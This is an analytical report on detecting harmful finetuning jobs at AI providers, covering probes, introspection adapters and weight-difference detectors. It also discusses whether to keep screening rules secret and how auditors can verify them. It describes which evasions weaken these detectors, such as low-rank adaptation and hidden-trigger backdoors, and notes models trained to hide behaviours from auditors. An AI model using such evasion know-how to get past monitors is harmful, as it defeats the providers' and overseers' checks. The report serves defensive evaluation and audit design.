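Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025) used these activations to build a probe for monitoring finetuned models in use. The probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. They trained it on activations from many finetuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, some harmless and some trained to handle harmful requests in encoded text. OpenAI's moderation classifier caught almost none of the encoded harmful requests.

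The probe was right more than 99% of the time on average. On three encodings that Youstra and colleagues had kept out of its training, its accuracy was 96.8%, 99.3% and 99.5%. A Claude model told to watch for hidden messages recognised every harmful request in most encodings, but only 46% of them in one. The probe adds little computing, because the model it monitors produces the activations anyway.

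But the probe depended on having similar examples in its training data. When Youstra and colleagues trained it only on ordinary text, it did poorly on encoded text. Adding one family of encodings to the training data improved it dramatically. An attacker who knows what the training data covered would look for something outside it, and Youstra and colleagues list the lack of tests against adaptive attacks as a limitation.

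They did find one thing that might help a defender. After removing the pattern that their probe had used, they could train another on what remained, and they repeated this about 100 times before accuracy began to fall. A provider could in principle choose one of these probes at random and keep the choice secret. With only about 100 to choose from, though, the choice would be no harder to guess than a threshold on a scale of 100 steps, and a job that fooled one probe might fool many.

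Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to get finetuned models to describe what they had learned. They trained several hundred versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, such as playing down the dangers of a faulty car. They then trained a single small add-on, the adapter, that makes each version report its behaviour when asked. A provider can attach the same adapter to a customer's model and ask the model general questions.

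For nine models with covert harmful finetuning, a program summarised the answers into five guesses about what each model had learned. At least one guess was right in 57.8% of 45 runs, and the method succeeded at least once for seven of the nine models. This result is more impressive because nothing in the adapter's training resembled these attacks.

This 57.8% is not comparable with the auditing agent's 56.2%, because the method produces five guesses for every model, including harmless ones. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge a high false positive rate. The adapter tends to report a false behaviour drawn from its training when a model has no hidden one. The method is better suited to suggesting what an investigator should check than to accepting or rejecting jobs.

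Shenoy and colleagues came closer to testing the adapter against resistance by using AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours whose makers had trained them not to disclose those behaviours. An investigating agent equipped with the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, against 53% with the next best tool. But the models had been trained to resist ordinary questioning, not the adapter. Shenoy and colleagues have since released the adapters and their code, so an attacker could now train a model against them.

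CANARY has the most extensive published tests against evasion of any detector. It runs 10 to 30 ordinary prompts through a model before and after finetuning and compares the activations (Parekh, 2026, *CANARY*). A sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates activations into features, filters out changes that mainly reflect writing style. The score is the size of the remaining change.

Parekh measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On a small model with 0.5 billion weights, CANARY reached 1.000 even when only 1% of the training examples were harmful. A comparison method that looked for harm in the model's replies found nothing until 7.5% of the examples were harmful. Parekh reports in the abstract that CANARY achieved a perfect score on four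 model architectures, but in the detailed results one of them reached only about 0.82, with 5% harmful data.

Parekh then tested three ways of evading CANARY on the small model. Two had little effect, leaving the AUROC at 0.95 or above. The other was simply to train with low-rank adaptation, an efficient method that Microsoft's service already uses, and it reduced the AUROC to between 0.82 and 0.86. Parekh calls this evasion self-defeating, because small updates also limit how much lasting harm an attacker can train in. But the lower range is the relevant one for a service that trains every customer's model this way.

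The difference is larger than it looks. If harmful and harmless scores both follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a detection rate of 50% at a 1% false positive rate. An AUROC of 0.83 corresponds to about 16%, and 0.70 to about 6%. (Real scores can depart from this pattern. The auditing agent with all its tools had an AUROC of 0.81, but its harmful scores were bunched near the top.)

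In October 2026, Bao, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* that CANARY had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.73 on models with 7 to 8 billion weights, mostly finetuned with low-rank adaptation. They were promoting a rival method and had to adapt CANARY to their experiments, so their figures may understate its performance. Still, the fall from 1.000 fits Parekh's own result for low-rank adaptation.

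Their method, TRACE, doesn't run the model at all. It subtracts the original weights from the finetuned ones and compares the change, $\Delta W$, with two reference changes: $\mu_C$, the average from models trained purely to comply with harmful requests, and $\mu_N$, the average from models trained on refusals or harmless tasks. It finds the non-negative amounts $\gamma_C$ and $\gamma_N$ for which $\gamma_C \mu_C + \gamma_N \mu_N$ comes closest to $\Delta W$, and the score is

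$$s_H = \frac{\gamma_C}{\gamma_C + \gamma_N}.$$

A score near 1 means the customer's training changed the model in much the same way as purely harmful training does. In the four main tests, the AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 1.00. In one test that is especially relevant to honest customers, Bao and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same harmful requests and changed only the replies, so that one model learned to comply and the other to refuse. TRACE told them apart with an AUROC of 0.99. A screen that looks only for harmful words would struggle to separate a customer teaching a model to refuse from one teaching it to comply.

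TRACE failed badly on models that misbehave only in response to a hidden trigger, a kind of harm its references didn't cover. Its AUROC was 0.23, so harmful models usually looked safer than harmless ones. After Bao and colleagues added references from models with the same kind of trigger, the AUROC rose to 0.72. Their main experiments don't include an attacker who knows the references and tries to avoid resembling them.

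### Testing with attackers who adapt

Results from related defences give little reason to expect detectors to hold up if they have not been tested against attackers who know them. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed 15 recent defences meant to make open-weight models resist harmful finetuning and tested six of them. When the attacker simply trained for longer, the model ended up more harmful than at release in all 72 runs, although one defence kept harm low on one model.

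A developer cannot change those defences once it releases a model's weights, while an attacker can take as long as they like to respond. A finetuning provider can replace a detector that starts to fail, if it notices. The 72 runs therefore don't predict how well a provider's screen would do, but they show how misleading a test can be when the attacker's effort is fixed in advance.

Zloczower and colleagues pass on advice from research on fooling image classifiers and other models. Testers should plot the attacker's success against the number of attempts and check that doubling the attempts doesn't increase it, because an attacker who can make 100 attempts can usually make 1,000. Zloczower and colleagues also measure whether the attacked model is still capable, since a model that produces harmful but incoherent text is of little use. Testers of a finetuning screen could apply the same standard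 and count an undetected job against the screen only if the resulting model does what the attacker wanted.

The tests also need many more harmless jobs. If a detector raises no false alarms on 300 independent harmless jobs, the tester can be 95% confident only that its false positive rate is below 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 jobs without a false alarm. Outside researchers rarely have so many, but OpenAI's customers have trained hundreds of thousands of models, almost all of them presumably harmless. A large provider could therefore measure its false positive rate much more accurately than any of the studies above.

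Kerckhoffs's principle applies to harm detectors mainly as a rule for evaluation. Judging a system as if the enemy knew it clearly carries over, but building it to survive exposure and publishing it may not. Nobody has shown how to build a detector that loses nothing when attackers learn its design. Publishing a detector may also help attackers, because anyone could then run it at home without risking an account or leaving the provider a record of their attempts.

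A provider can keep its detector secret and still follow Kerckhoffs's principle. It would give its testers everything, including the detector's weights, prompts and thresholds, and let them adapt their attacks until more effort stopped helping. It would then plan around the detection rate that remained, because it may not find out when attackers learn the design. Random inspection also depends on this rate. If a provider inspects 20% of jobs at random and inspections detect 50% of the harmful jobs they cover, it has a 65% chance of catching at least one of ten harmful jobs. If informed attackers cut the detection rate to 10%, that chance falls to 18%.

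## When hiding the rules helps, and whom it harms

If a detector catches fewer harmful jobs once attackers know its design, the provider has a reason to keep the design secret that the owner of a good cipher lacks. Hall and colleagues, who argue for openness in AI, concede this difference. AI systems rely on measurable stand-ins for what their makers want, and according to Goodhart's law, an adage from economics, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Disclosing the measure can therefore make the system less useful, and as far as they know, this problem has no good analogue in security research. They add that anyone who studies a system without knowing its measures will understand it poorly.

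A finetuning screen is meant to prevent harm, but it relies on stand-ins because the provider can score only the text of a file and a model's replies to some prompts.

### Hidden pits and hidden cameras

Many computer security experts hold that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers hold that loose lips sink ships. Peter Swire, an American law professor, tried to explain this disagreement in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004). He argued that whether disclosure improves security depends on how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Open-source programmers assume that disclosure helps mainly defenders, while on a military base it helps mainly attackers. Swire called the case where it helps both "information sharing" and the case where it helps neither "public domain".

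An earlier draft, Swire (2001), *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, explains when secrecy works using the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may stop the first trespasser, but not one who has seen it before or heard about it from a friend. The value of hiding it depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt and whether they share what they learn.

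Hiding the screening rules is less likely to help in a finetuning service, because attackers can submit many jobs, learn something from each answer and share what they learn. Microsoft also applies the same thresholds to every customer, so a method that gets one customer past the screening may work for the others.

Swire suggested moving the pits between attacks, much as a provider can draw fresh test prompts. He also pointed out that a hidden camera, unlike a pit, can work without the intruder noticing it. Monitoring a finetuned model in use can also go unnoticed, as long as the provider's reactions don't reveal it. If the provider suspends an account minutes after a harmful prompt, the attacker can guess which prompt triggered the suspension.

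The other half of Swire's model favours secrecy. He concluded that disclosure helps defenders most when many outsiders have to repair their own systems and can't be informed without also alerting attackers. A finetuning provider runs one screen on its own servers and can repair it without telling anyone. Other providers might benefit from what the provider learns, but it can tell them in confidence.

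### Why openness might make no difference

In 2002, the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson proved in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that under ideal conditions it makes no difference whether a system is open or closed. He starts from a model of how software improves as testers find and repair its flaws. After $t$ tests, the chance that the next one reveals a flaw is about $K/t$, where $K$ depends on the quality of the original code.

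Suppose that hiding the code makes flaws $\lambda$ times harder to find. If only attackers face this handicap, their chance of success per attempt falls to $K/\lambda t$. But if the testers also worked without the code, their $t$ tests did only as much good as $t/\lambda$ tests with it. More flaws remain, and the attackers' chance is back at

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{K}{t/\lambda} = \frac{K}{t}.$$

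A finetuning provider seems to be in the first, more favourable position, because its own testers can see the design and attackers can't. Anderson cites an estimate that $\lambda$ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. If a screen were similar, secrecy would make attackers work three to five times as hard, which is useful but small compared with the protection a cryptographic key provides.

Anderson's proof assumes that a system has many independent flaws, that people find them at random and that the owner repairs each one immediately. Harm detectors fit these assumptions poorly. An attacker whose job gets through doesn't report it, so the provider may not know there is anything to repair. The provider may also be unable to repair a flaw without rejecting more honest customers. Openness helps defenders in the model because every discovery leads to a repair, so if many discoveries don't,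 openness helps attackers more.

The flaws aren't independent either, since a detector that misses one model with a hidden trigger will probably miss others. Anderson describes how related flaws can undo years of apparent security. For about 20 years, few people outside the payment industry paid attention to the processors that banks used to protect cash machine PINs. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

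Attackers also benefit when a system has many flaws. In Anderson's example, a system has a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find one of them. A defender who tests for a million hours has about a 0.1% chance of having found that flaw first. If a screen misses a similarly large number of harmful jobs, fixing those gaps one at a time achieves little, whether or not the rules are secret.

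Anderson's other observations weaken the case for secrecy. A company's paid testers are often much worse at finding flaws than hostile outsiders, and companies tend to keep quiet about flaws until publicity forces them to act. So a provider that keeps its screen secret still needs testers who want the screen to fail.

### Tax returns, stolen cards and spam

Other organisations also hide the rules they use to select people. The US tax agency, the IRS, scores tax returns with a secret formula called DIF to help decide which to audit. Cofone and Strandburg, in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, point out that Americans can find out their credit scores but not their DIF scores. Judges have accepted the argument that people could use the scores to avoid audits. More generally, the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold law enforcement guidelines if disclosure "could reasonably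 be expected to risk circumvention of the law".

Secrecy suits tax audits well by Swire's criteria. Most people file once a year and never see their score. If no audit follows, they can't tell whether the score was low or the agency was busy with other cases.

Credit card companies hide how they detect fraud and often change their methods so that criminals can't adapt. A thief sees immediately whether a payment went through, but the company may block the card after a few suspicious attempts. Spammers can test messages on their own accounts as often as they like, so a secret spam filter is hard to evade mainly because it is complicated and keeps changing. A finetuning service falls between these two cases, because finetuning jobs take longer than test emails but an attacker may be able to replace a lost account.

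A high DIF score can lead to an audit, in which the taxpayer can produce records and explain them, whereas in a finetuning service the hidden rule itself rejects the job. The tax example therefore supports hiding how a provider chooses jobs for closer inspection more than it supports hiding why a job failed.

### When fear of gaming justifies secrecy

The law professors Cofone and Strandburg think organisations use the danger of gaming too freely as an excuse for secrecy. In their analysis, disclosure causes harmful gaming only if the rule relies on a loose proxy, an imperfect sign of what the organisation cares about. People must also understand the rule well enough to know how to change that sign, and be able to change it with an amount of effort that is worth the effort to them. Finally, the change must lead to a wrong decision. People who pay their debts on time because they learned that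 this improves a credit score become better borrowers, so they aren't gaming the rule.

Disclosing a screening rule does less damage when the sign it looks for is an important part of the harmful activity. For example, a hypothetical rule might treat a last-minute plane ticket bought with cash as a sign of drug smuggling. A smuggler who learns the rule could book two weeks ahead by credit card. But cash leaves less of a trail, and smugglers may not know their plans that early, so avoiding the sign could hurt their business.

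Two of their reassurances don't apply well to finetuning. They consider false input a minor problem because organisations can often get data from third parties, but a finetuning customer writes or chooses every line of the file. They also expect complicated rules to be hard to game, since a person would have to change many features together. That makes it hard to succeed in one attempt, but a finetuning customer can revise a file and submit it again.

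Their distinction between loose and tight proxies is more helpful. A list of forbidden words is a loose proxy for harm, because an attacker can avoid the words and keep the meaning. The finished model's behaviour is a tighter proxy, because a model that refuses harmful requests in every situation is useless to an attacker. The provider can't test every situation, so it still needs to keep its test prompts secret, but it loses little by disclosing that it tests for refusals.

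Cofone and Strandburg also warn that organisations have their own reasons for secrecy and may be able to reduce gaming in other ways, such as designing a better rule. Swire argues in a draft that monopolies and government agencies tend to hide more than is good for society. A provider that says its rules must stay secret should therefore be able to explain which detail would help an attacker, and how.

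### How secrecy can make a rule less accurate

Honest people respond to rules too, and hiding a rule makes them respond badly. Researchers in strategic classification study how people change their data to get a favourable decision and how the decision-maker allows for it. Most of this research assumes that everyone knows the rule. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when people have to guess the rule from other people's results.

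In an invented example, a provider scores each file from 0 to 100 for how clean it looks. The files of 500 honest customers are spread evenly between 50 and 100, ten per point, and those of 50 attackers between 0 and 50, one per point. Anyone can raise a score by editing the file, but raising it by more than 20 points isn't worth the effort. The provider announces a threshold of 70. Every honest customer can reach it and no attacker can, so the provider makes no mistakes.

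Now suppose the provider hides the threshold and customers guess that it is 65. Those with scores between 65 and 70 change nothing and fail. Those between 50 and 65 edit their files up to 65 and also fail. The guessed threshold misclassifies only the 50 files between 65 and 70, but 200 honest customers lose. If customers guess 75 instead, those below 55 give up because they would need to raise their scores by more than 20 points, and 50 honest customers lose.

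Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting rise in the error rate the "price of opacity". Here the rise is 36 percentage points for the guess of 65 and 9 for the guess of 75. They proved that hiding the rule always raises the error rate if the share of people whose outcome depends on knowing the rule is more than twice the public rule's error rate.

In their model, hiding the rule turns some passes into failures but never the reverse. It therefore works like making the rule stricter, which a provider may want if it fears harmful jobs much more than it values honest ones. Suppose the attackers in the example are willing to edit by more, up to 25 points. Five of them then get past a public threshold of 70. If the provider hides the threshold and everyone guesses 65, all five fail, along with 200 honest customers. But a public threshold of 75 would also stop all five, and only 50 honest customers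 would fail.

The stricter public rule works better here because even determined attackers can only partly disguise a harmful file. If they could disguise it completely, they would get past any public threshold but would still have to guess a hidden one. The example also gives everyone a single attempt, whereas in practice both customers and attackers can try again after a bad guess.

Ghalme and colleagues tested the idea on 20,222 loans from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other. When simulated applicants knew the rule, the rule was about as accurate as a simple classifier on unaltered data, which was right 84% of the time. Hiding the rule reduced accuracy by about nine percentage points when applicants had seen only a few other decisions, and by about four when they had seen 4,096. When applicants had seen few decisions, roughly half of the good applicants whom the public rule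 would have approved were refused. One simulated applicant would have been approved without changing anything, but saw mostly refusals among their contacts, altered the application and was refused.

These results depend on simulated behaviour, and applicants counted as "good" if Prosper had given them a high grade, not if they had repaid their loans. In another test, with artificial data, hiding the rule improved accuracy. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) presents an economic model in which a firm benefits from disclosure under a broad set of conditions, though not necessarily all.

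Any advantage from secrecy may not last if the rule stays the same. In an experiment in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025), a fixed hidden classifier lost its advantage within 100 observations. When the decision-maker chose at random among several classifiers, people remained uncertain even after full disclosure, because they couldn't know which one they would face. Announced random inspections work similarly.

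But changing a hidden rule can mislead honest people who rely on past decisions. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) models people who respond to a weighted average of earlier rules, with weights set by a parameter $\gamma$. Hiding the current rule instead of disclosing it can multiply the limit on the decision-maker's mistakes by $1/(1-\gamma)$, or by ten when $\gamma = 0.9$.

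### What rejected customers report

Customers of finetuning services have described this kind of guessing. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that the company had rejected a training file as unsafe for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models but accepted it for GPT-3.5. The customer had run every entry through OpenAI's public moderation classifier at a very strict setting of 0.001, and none were flagged. Another customer replied that nobody can invest time and money in a dataset "only to have the same data set blocked a month later".

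According to the error message, the file contained too many examples that violated OpenAI's policies or attempted to create outputs that did. The message didn't specify which, or identify a category or line. The customer in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, the thread mentioned earlier, received the same message. A second customer there reported the same problem and wondered whether OpenAI had recently changed its policies.

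In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, the customer's model failed on a dataset that had passed before. The customer described the data as questions about analysing data, with a plan of steps as the answer. The customer could not tell whether the cause was a fault in OpenAI's system, a new rule or a problem in the data until a reply announced OpenAI's update. That reply advised waiting a day or two before retrying a rejected job.

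Microsoft's customers have had similar trouble. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, quoted a message that gave the type of harm as violence but listed no harmful lines. Cohen removed every conversation that OpenAI's public classifier flagged and tried again, with the same result. The data included scenes from films and television, which may well have been violent without being meant to cause harm. Cohen then asked whether the moderation could be bypassed.

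These complaints come from a few individuals, so we can't use them to estimate how often such rejections happen. Customers whose jobs succeed have little reason to post, and nobody outside the companies can check whether the rejected files were as harmless as their owners thought. After the unexplained rejections, the customers tested their files on a substitute classifier, removed what it flagged, compared results across models and submitted again. An attacker would do much the same, so leaving honest customers guessing makes attackers harder to recognise by their behaviour.

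### What a provider can tell its customers

Whatever the law may require, a provider can judge each detail by asking whether it helps people make a job harmless or only helps them make it look harmless. The ratings below are judgements based on the arguments above, because no study has measured them.

| Detail | Use to an honest customer | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Full definitions of the harm categories | High | Low |
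| Notice of a fault or a change in the rules | High | Low |
| Whether the file or the finished model failed | High | Moderate |
| A few of the flagged lines | High | Moderate |
| Every flagged line | High | High |
| Exact score and threshold | High near the threshold | High |
| Test prompts | Low | High |

Definitions and notices of changes are the easiest to disclose. OpenAI could explain what it prohibits under "advice" without revealing how it detects violations. It could also announce that it had changed a rule, or that a fault had caused mistaken rejections. Attackers would learn that some of their earlier results were out of date, but not what had replaced the old rule.

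Whether to show customers the flagged lines is harder to decide. Seeing them can help an honest customer, who may not know which lines are a problem, but an attacker usually knows which lines are harmful and wants to know which of them the provider missed. A complete list reveals this, because every harmful line not on it got through. A few examples reveal much less and may still be enough for an honest customer to recognise a mislabelled batch or a violent film scene.

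Hiding the threshold protects the screen only briefly, but it can lead honest customers to edit too little or give up. A provider could instead offer a public checking tool and guarantee that any file the tool accepts will pass the first round of screening. Customers could then check their data before paying for a job. Attackers could also practise on the tool, so the guarantee should not cover the test of the finished model or any random inspection. The provider would also have to plan for harmful files that the tool accepts.

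Providers could also release information in stages. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a model in which the decision-maker gradually reveals partial information, enough for qualified people to pass but too little for unqualified people to game the rule. Hikri and Rosenfeld's *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) studies a decision-maker who must disclose part of a classifier and chooses which part to disclose so that its decisions are as accurate as possible. A provider with that choice might improve its own accuracy and still leave a rejected customer with no idea what to fix.

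For cases like Cohen's film dialogue, human review may help more than further detail about the rule. The customer could explain what the data is for, and the reviewer could overturn the rejection without revealing how the screen works. Attackers could also appeal with a false explanation, so a successful appeal should lead to a closer test of the finished model.

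## What an auditor must be able to see

A reviewer who handles appeals sees only the cases customers complain about, and nobody complains when a harmful job gets through. To find out how well a hidden rule works, an auditor has to see much more than customers do. A provider can allow this without telling customers anything new. In 1993, for example, the US government let a panel of outside experts examine the Skipjack cipher while it stayed secret.

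### Five questions about a hidden rule

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of an AI company as one in which independent experts verify the company's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks depend on deep but secure access to non-public information. An auditor examining a screening rule has five questions to answer.

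| Question | Evidence the auditor needs | What a customer can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule exist? | Text of the rule, running code, classifier weights | That something rejects files, and roughly why |
| Did the provider apply it? | Stored files, scores, thresholds and verdicts | The verdicts on their own jobs |
| Does it catch what it should? | Test results, planted harmful jobs, samples of accepted and rejected files | Some mistaken rejections, almost no missed harm |
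| Does it treat similar customers alike? | Verdicts from many accounts | Only what other customers tell them |
| When did it change? | Dated versions of the rule, weights and test prompts | That an old file gets a new verdict |

Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a rule exists, as with OpenAI's undocumented screening of training files. A company can also write a policy and never build the program to enforce it. An auditor therefore has to compare the text of the rule with the code that runs.

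An auditor can check whether the provider applied its rule by picking past jobs at random, running the stored version of the rule on the stored files and comparing the results with the recorded verdicts. If the provider departed from its rule in 1% of jobs, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one such job. For tests of a finished model, the provider must also save the prompts and replies, because a second run may give a different result by chance. Microsoft keeps only the final verdict, which would rule out this check and make a model that barely passed look the same in its records as one that passed easily.

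A provider could also delete awkward jobs from its logs before the auditor arrives. To detect this, the auditor can collect a sample of job numbers and rejection messages from customers and look for them in the logs. Billing records would be less useful at Microsoft, which doesn't charge for rejected jobs.

Harmful jobs that the rule accepts are harder to find than harmless jobs that it rejects. In the invented month described earlier, the provider rejected 63 of 1,000 jobs and missed six harmful ones. An auditor could read all 63 rejected files and find the 49 harmless ones. But the six missed jobs are among the 937 accepted ones, and a random sample of 100 would have only about an even chance of including any of them. With access to the scores, the auditor could start with the 151 accepted jobs that scored between 0.5 and 0.8, which include four of the six. The other two scored below 0.5,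 and even a careful reader would mistake some harmful files for harmless ones.

The auditor also needs to plant harmful jobs and count how many the screen catches. If it catches 70 of 100 independent jobs, the true detection rate for jobs of that kind is probably between 60% and 78%. Some of the planted jobs should come from testers who have studied the detector, or the result will apply only to attackers who haven't.

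Microsoft says it uses the same thresholds for all customers, but no customer can confirm this. Comparing customers' rejection rates can mislead, because a film studio and a bank submit very different data. A better test is to remove the account details from a set of files and run the rule again. If any verdicts change for reasons other than chance, the rule depends on who the customer is. If the false positive rate were 5% for one group of customers and 10% for another, outsiders without the provider's records would need about 435 harmless jobs from each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

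An auditor needs dated versions of a screening rule to tell whether it has changed. Customers sometimes notice first, when a dataset that used to pass fails, but that failure alone doesn't show that the rule changed. Changes also limit how long an audit stays valid. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that it lapse automatically once its main assumptions no longer hold. An audit of a screening rule should therefore name the version examined.

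### What test jobs can and cannot reveal

An auditor who tries to answer these questions by submitting jobs, as a customer does, has only black-box access, which means choosing inputs and seeing outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) explains why this is too little for a rigorous audit and describes three other kinds of access. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as a model's activations. White-box access covers the whole system, including its weights and the ability to finetune it. "Outside-the-box" access covers surrounding information, such as source code, documentation, training data and the results of internal tests.

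Most of the evidence in the table above is outside-the-box. White-box access mainly helps an auditor find what a detector misses. An auditor who has the weights can calculate which small changes to an input would lower its score the most, while an outsider has to find them by trial and error.

Black-box tests can reveal a failure, but no finite number of them can rule out others. They are especially unreliable for finding hidden triggers. They also don't let an auditor study the parts of a system separately, and Casper and colleagues give input and output filters as an example. If a finetuned model seems to refuse a harmful request, an outsider can't tell whether the model kept its safeguards or a filter blocked its reply. If only the filter worked, the screening rules let a harmful finetuning job through, and nobody would know until the filter failed too.

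Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the tests can change how a model responds to them without fixing the underlying flaw. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted to a similar practice. Software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and switched on the full pollution controls only during them. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. A finetuning provider could likewise apply a stricter threshold to accounts it knows belong to an auditor.

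An auditor should submit some jobs from accounts that look like any other customer's and compare the results. Because the provider's terms forbid harmful jobs, it would have to agree to this in advance, without knowing which accounts the auditor will use or when. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers and developers to create "safe harbors", which protect researchers and auditors from legal trouble if they act in good faith and follow established practice.

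*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system. It works whatever is inside the system and carries fewer risks than stronger access. The Volkswagen case shows that the results match how the system would behave in practice only if the company can't recognise the tester, though the paper says the match is guaranteed. Records cover every customer but come from the provider. An auditor with both black-box access and records can check whether the verdicts on planted jobs appear correctly in the logs.

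Casper and colleagues base their case on a survey of earlier research, not on an experiment in which several teams audited the same system with different levels of access. So we know what auditors can do with stronger access, but not how many more problems it would help them find in a finetuning screen.

### What reviewers of Anthropic saw

How far readers can trust an audit depends on how much the auditor had to take on faith. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about one system. At the highest, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. They call level 1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline. The leading companies should aim for level 2 soon, while levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. (Some of the authors work for organisations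 that assess AI companies, so they would benefit if audits spread.)

At level 1, an auditor of a finetuning screen could report how the rule performed in tests, but would largely have to take the provider's word that it applies the same rule to customers.

The best public record of such work comes from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In 2026 it reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports on its own models. These reviews didn't cover finetuning screens, but they show what an outsider learns from material the public can't see.

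Anthropic argued in its February report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from a model automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed in May but found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its models were being used, and its summary of the survey counted one missing response as negative. It is hard for an auditor to find such an error without seeing the underlying answers.

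In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's August report, using only the internal version. The report claimed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The reviewers' best guess was that this claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

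The withheld examples therefore weakened one of the reasons for believing the verdict, but didn't overturn it. This matters because a model's abilities can grow quickly, so a safety case that depends on their limits won't last. Similarly, a finetuning provider might have a good record because few attackers have tried, and a reader couldn't tell this from a public statement that the provider had seen no serious misuse.

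A true statement can leave out a lot, as a dispute over how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research shows. In its public August report, Anthropic estimated that the speedup was considerable but less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks were low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Similarly, a provider could truthfully say that a finetuned model was below its limit of 5% harmful replies when the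 measured rate was 4.9%.

Readers can check very little of this for themselves. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published with the second review, that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. But METR had kept the right to reveal that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. An auditor of a finetuning screen could insist on the same terms, so that the public would know which conclusions it had to accept on trust, even though it wouldn't learn the thresholds.

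### Four objections to letting auditors in

A provider may fear that auditors will leak the rule, and attackers have targeted METR. In March 2026, they stole one of its access keys for public AI models. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but regards both incidents as near misses.

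Leaking the detector's weights would harm the provider most. A leaked threshold would do little harm, since attackers can find it anyway, and the provider can replace leaked test prompts.

An auditor can work with the weights on the provider's premises or servers, without taking a copy. Casper and colleagues describe two ways of doing this. Auditors can visit a secure room at the company, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. They can also develop their tests on a mock system and send them to the company to run on the real one, which is cheaper and safer but requires trusting the company to run the tests properly. Casper and colleagues also point out that AI companies regularly try to hire each other's researchers, so a company's own employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on what they know.

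Critics more often worry that auditors will be too friendly. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that they already are. By METR's own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges doubts that METR would meet the legal standards of independence for accountants, and adds that Anthropic can withdraw METR's powers at any time.

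A field experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that the terms of an audit can greatly affect how truthfully auditors report. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Economists led by Esther Duflo had some auditors assigned at random, paid from a central fund and checked by a second measurement. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they checked reduced their pollution. Brundage and colleagues recommend similar protections for AI, including disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they check.

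Auditors are also scarce. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single pilot, and SE Gyges considers METR too thinly staffed to oversee even one company. But auditing a finetuning screen is a much smaller task than auditing a whole company. A computer can do most of the work of rerunning 300 decisions, and people are needed mainly to read doubtful files and design the planted attacks. Designing those attacks takes rare expertise, so a shortage of auditors would hinder measuring the detection rate more than answering the other questions.

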